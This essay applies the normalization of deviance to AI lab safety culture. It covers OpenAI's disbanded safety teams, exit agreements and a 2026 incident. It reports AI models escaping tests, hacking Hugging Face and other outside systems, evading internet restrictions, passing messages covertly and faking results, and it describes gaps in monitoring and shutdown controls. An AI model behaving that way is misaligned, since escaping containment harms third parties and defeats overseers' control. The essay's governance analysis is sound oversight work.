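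NASA redesigned the joint and set up a new safety office at its headquarters. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing seven more people. A piece of insulating foam had fallen off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing.

NASA's design requirements did not allow foam to hit the shuttle. Yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that tanks had shed foam on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which it had pictures. Because the shuttle had always come home despite the foam, managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers made three requests for pictures of the wing, but managers obtained none. The board noted that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe.

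The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which Diane Vaughan advised, gave NASA's organizational habits as much weight as the foam that struck the shuttle in explaining the 2003 accident. Managers had a screen saver that counted down to a launch deadline in February 2004. NASA's safety staff got much of their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedules or costs.

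*Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, explains where such pressure comes from. It describes an organization working within three limits. Beyond the first it goes broke, beyond the second its staff can't cope with the work, and beyond the third it has an accident. Managers push for lower costs, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both move the work towards an accident. People notice every month how much they spend and how tired they are, but they rarely find out how close they came to disaster. Weakening one of several layers of protection usually has no visible effect.

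Suppose a laboratory's safety test originally takes 20 days, and managers shorten it by 10% before each release because the last release went well. After ten releases the test takes seven days, although nobody approved a single cut of more than 10%. Only a comparison with the original test would reveal how much has changed.

NASA drifted even though it had no shareholders, so a nonprofit laboratory with a tight schedule could drift in the same way. A commercial laboratory also faces pressure from investors and paying customers.

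### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised the team, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. This was the first of four such changes in about two years.

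| Team | Its work | When OpenAI ended it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI more capable than people | May 2024 | Members joined other research groups |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for human-level AI | October 2024 | Members moved to other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining the mission to staff and the public | February 2026 | Members moved, and its leader became "chief futurist" |
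| Preparedness | Measuring dangerous abilities in new models | Mid-2026 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework stayed in force |

OpenAI said it was integrating Superalignment's work more deeply across its research. But Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team never received its promised share.

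Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, resigned in October 2024, saying he wanted to publish more freely. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for human-level AI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. Five months later, Fortune (2025) reported his complaint that a new OpenAI post misdescribed the company's cautious release of GPT-2 in 2019. He thought the post favoured releasing models unless someone had overwhelming proof of immediate danger, a burden of proof that the space shuttle Columbia's engineers had also faced.

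OpenAI called the end of the Mission Alignment team a routine reorganization in a fast-moving company. That is plausible, since the team had only six or seven members and its job was closer to communication than to testing. The end of the Preparedness team is more worrying because that team measured dangers directly. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI dissolved the team right before the company's most serious accident.

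### Whether dispersing a team weakens its work

There is a good argument for spreading safety staff through a company, because a separate team may not see a model until it is nearly finished, while someone who works alongside the people building it can object months earlier. But a researcher who is moved this way may get a new manager who is responsible for the deadline and decides her pay. Long-term research that helps no current product may lose the only team that would do it. And there may be nobody left to connect strange results from different groups.

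A company that breaks up its safety team could measure the effect by comparing the year before with the year after. Suppose a laboratory breaks up a team of 30. A year later, 27 of its members are still at the company and spend 40% of their time on safety, the equivalent of about 11 full-time researchers. Sixty engineers who had never worked on safety now spend 15% of their time on it, adding the equivalent of nine more. The total has fallen from 30 to 20, but safety objections changed nine launches that year, up from four the year before. Only two of the team's eight long-term projects still have someone in charge. Breaking up the team has strengthened the checks on current products and nearly ended the long-term research.

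Without figures like these from OpenAI, outsiders rely heavily on what people say when they leave. Such statements are a biased sample, since people who are happy with a reorganization don't resign over it. But if the people who leave are mostly those who object, their departures can themselves weaken the team's work.

### The exit agreements

For years, OpenAI also discouraged departing staff from speaking out. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had asked them to sign an agreement that barred them from criticizing it for life and from revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused, or later broke the agreement, could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

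Sam Altman apologized for a provision that let OpenAI take back former employees' earned shares. He said that he hadn't known about it and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI this power. The company removed the terms from its exit papers and released former employees from their promises not to criticize it.

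OpenAI may well never have used the power, but the threat could still keep former employees quiet. Their silence matters for the normalization of deviance because people who have just left still remember the old standard and no longer have a job there to lose. In June 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees, most of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*. They asked companies to drop such agreements and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts.

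### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The first row below comes from a New York Times report excerpted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The other rows come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

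| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Months earlier | Two employees emailed executives that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests | Executives said the tests had to move quickly so that models came out on time |
| Late May | An internal team saw models passing messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
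| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to a test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| July 4 and 5 | The models' activity crashed an internal service, and staff found signs of a break-in | Staff repaired the service, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | Another alert | Staff began stopping the tests that day |

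The break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11, four days after the tests resumed. On-call staff decided to continue in June. In its account of the July restart, OpenAI doesn't say who approved it. The company has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve a restart, which suggests this was unclear at the time.

The June decision closely follows Vaughan's sequence. Staff noticed a danger sign, investigated it, accepted it and carried on. The test was meant to measure how well models could attack software, so activity that looked like an attack may have seemed normal. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while."

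But part of the failure fits another of Vaughan's ideas better. She used "structural secrecy" to describe how dividing work among many groups keeps information from the people who need it, even if nobody is hiding anything. One team saw the activity in May, and a different team repaired the damage in July. OpenAI also had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Someone from the monitoring team working alongside the testers might have noticed the gap, which favours dispersal. But one of OpenAI's main remedies was to centralize its incident response.

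The emails to executives are harder to explain as a communication failure because, if the New York Times report is right, senior people knew of the weakness and put the schedule first. In *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless to keep testing after staff had detected the behaviour. Such judgements are easier in hindsight, since security staff deal with many alerts that turn out to be harmless. Still, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response."

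OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) covers July 7 to 13, the period the company had defined as in scope. That period left out every warning in the table, so the investigators could learn a lot about what the models did but much less about why people had let the tests continue. A commenter on the LessWrong version noted that OpenAI had planned for two days of work on its premises but invited the investigators back twice when that proved too little.

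Around October 1, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on its own investigation. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact, and he said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on handling information, but gave no specifics (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The three denied wrongdoing in a joint letter and wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". Outsiders can't tell who is right. But even if OpenAI had good reasons, keeping them secret lets the remaining staff assume the worst, and some may decide that talking to an outside investigator isn't worth the risk.

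### Pauses, a shelved model and new reviews

OpenAI also took several expensive steps that a company with no safety standards left would not have taken. On August 18 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28.

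It also introduced a rule that staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is false. Soon afterward, on September 20, a model in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. An alert went out within 15 minutes and someone acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. If the alert counted as severe, that was about two hours longer than the rule allowed.

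OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. OpenAI's *Control Room* later described a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

On September 28, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorized behaviour.

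Some of these decisions are stronger evidence than others. The August pause followed serious harm to another company, and by the end of that month Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, as Sabin (2026) notes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. The September pause is more convincing because OpenAI stopped its most valuable work after a much smaller breach. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence because the company acted on its own test results before any customer had the model.

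OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company shelved the model, also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. This would shift the burden of proof to those who want to continue, who would have to show that the run is safe. In November the company divided a model's life into research, use by its own staff, and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

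Whether such a review works depends on who can overrule it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders may approve or reject them, and the foundation's committee oversees those decisions. Written standards can also lag behind the technology. OpenAI said in the framework that it would update the document before any model reached the most dangerous level of ability. Not For Private Gain found that the company had placed Astra at that level for cyberattacks without first updating the framework.

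It is too early to say whether the new caution will last. NASA also made real reforms after Challenger, and the old pattern was back within 17 years.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic argued it had less need for a pause like OpenAI's because its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require one. Yet between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

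*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Publishing such a critical assessment of its own product counts in Anthropic's favour. But people made the configuration mistake, and an assessment of the models' behaviour does not explain why nobody caught it sooner. In late November Anthropic delayed training its next model, partly to improve security, which is hard to reconcile with its August argument.

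Google DeepMind provides a simpler example of a commitment that stayed the same on paper while the company made an exception in practice. Google usually published a safety report, called a model card, with each major model. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without one, explaining that the release was "experimental", and published a short card about three weeks later. That August, sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking an international safety commitment, and Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. By calling the release experimental, Google was able to make the model public before the report was ready. A laboratory that makes such an exception should write down when it ends, so that the next team doesn't treat it as the rule.

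### Five practices

| Practice | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| A reporting line outside product management | The person who needs the launch judges the objection to it |
| Authority to stop work | Staff see a danger and wait for permission |
| A public record of promised resources | A promise shrinks without anyone openly breaking it |
| Protected dissent | People who remember the old standard keep quiet |
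| Outside review | Insiders compare this year with last year and see nothing wrong |

A laboratory can adapt the Columbia board's recommendation. Safety staff can sit with product teams, where they will hear about problems early, while a head of safety outside product management sets their pay and the laboratory's directors approve their budget. This keeps most of the benefit of dispersing safety staff. If the chief executive overrules the head of safety, the directors should receive both sides' reasons in writing before the launch.

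Stopping work should be easier than restarting it. Anyone on call should be able to halt a test without asking permission, as OpenAI's on-call staff could have done on June 27. To restart it, someone with no stake in the schedule should have to sign a statement that compares the problem with the original safety rule rather than the most recent exception to it. Some stops will turn out to be unnecessary. A board should worry if the log shows no unnecessary stops, because that means staff are stopping work only when they are certain.

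OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power to safety work shows why a record of resources needs exact units. The 20% applied to what the company had secured by July 2023, so it could become a tiny share of what the company had later. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of computing power, promises 20 to a safety team, and doubles its total every year. After three years it has 800 units, and the promised 20 are 2.5% of them. If the promise meant 20 units of use spread over four years, the team gets five a year, or 0.6% of the 800. Managers could say they had kept the promise, while the team might reasonably feel cheated. The laboratory could avoid the dispute by publishing, every three months, how much computing power the team was entitled to, requested and received.

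California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some dissent. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish employees for reporting certain dangers, or to use contracts to prevent such reports. The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass reports to directors at least every three months. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

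The law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A sales engineer who discovers a problem isn't protected. The law also defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so a researcher worried about careless monitoring might not be sure it applies. It protects reports to managers and government officials, but not conversations with an outside evaluator like METR. A company can protect those conversations by promising in its contract with the evaluator not to punish staff for what they say.

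OpenAI now lets any employee nominate a safety incident for publication. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Since that group is made up of company leaders, a stronger rule would send disputed cases to the foundation's safety committee.

Outside reviewers need to be able to find things that the company did not think to show them. In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, the company announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the access was much narrower than Altman had promised. Only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. If someone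 who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI answered that no standards for this kind of review exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that evaluators can ask to speak to others. Those are fair points about a pilot, but reviewers with this level of access could easily have missed the most useful warnings before the Hugging Face incident, which were in employees' emails and in what one team had noticed in May.

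METR has recorded 44 incidents in which AI agents defied their users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. These researchers should also choose which dates to examine. Between incidents, a reviewer could rerun the laboratory's safety test from two years ago, at its original length, on the newest model.
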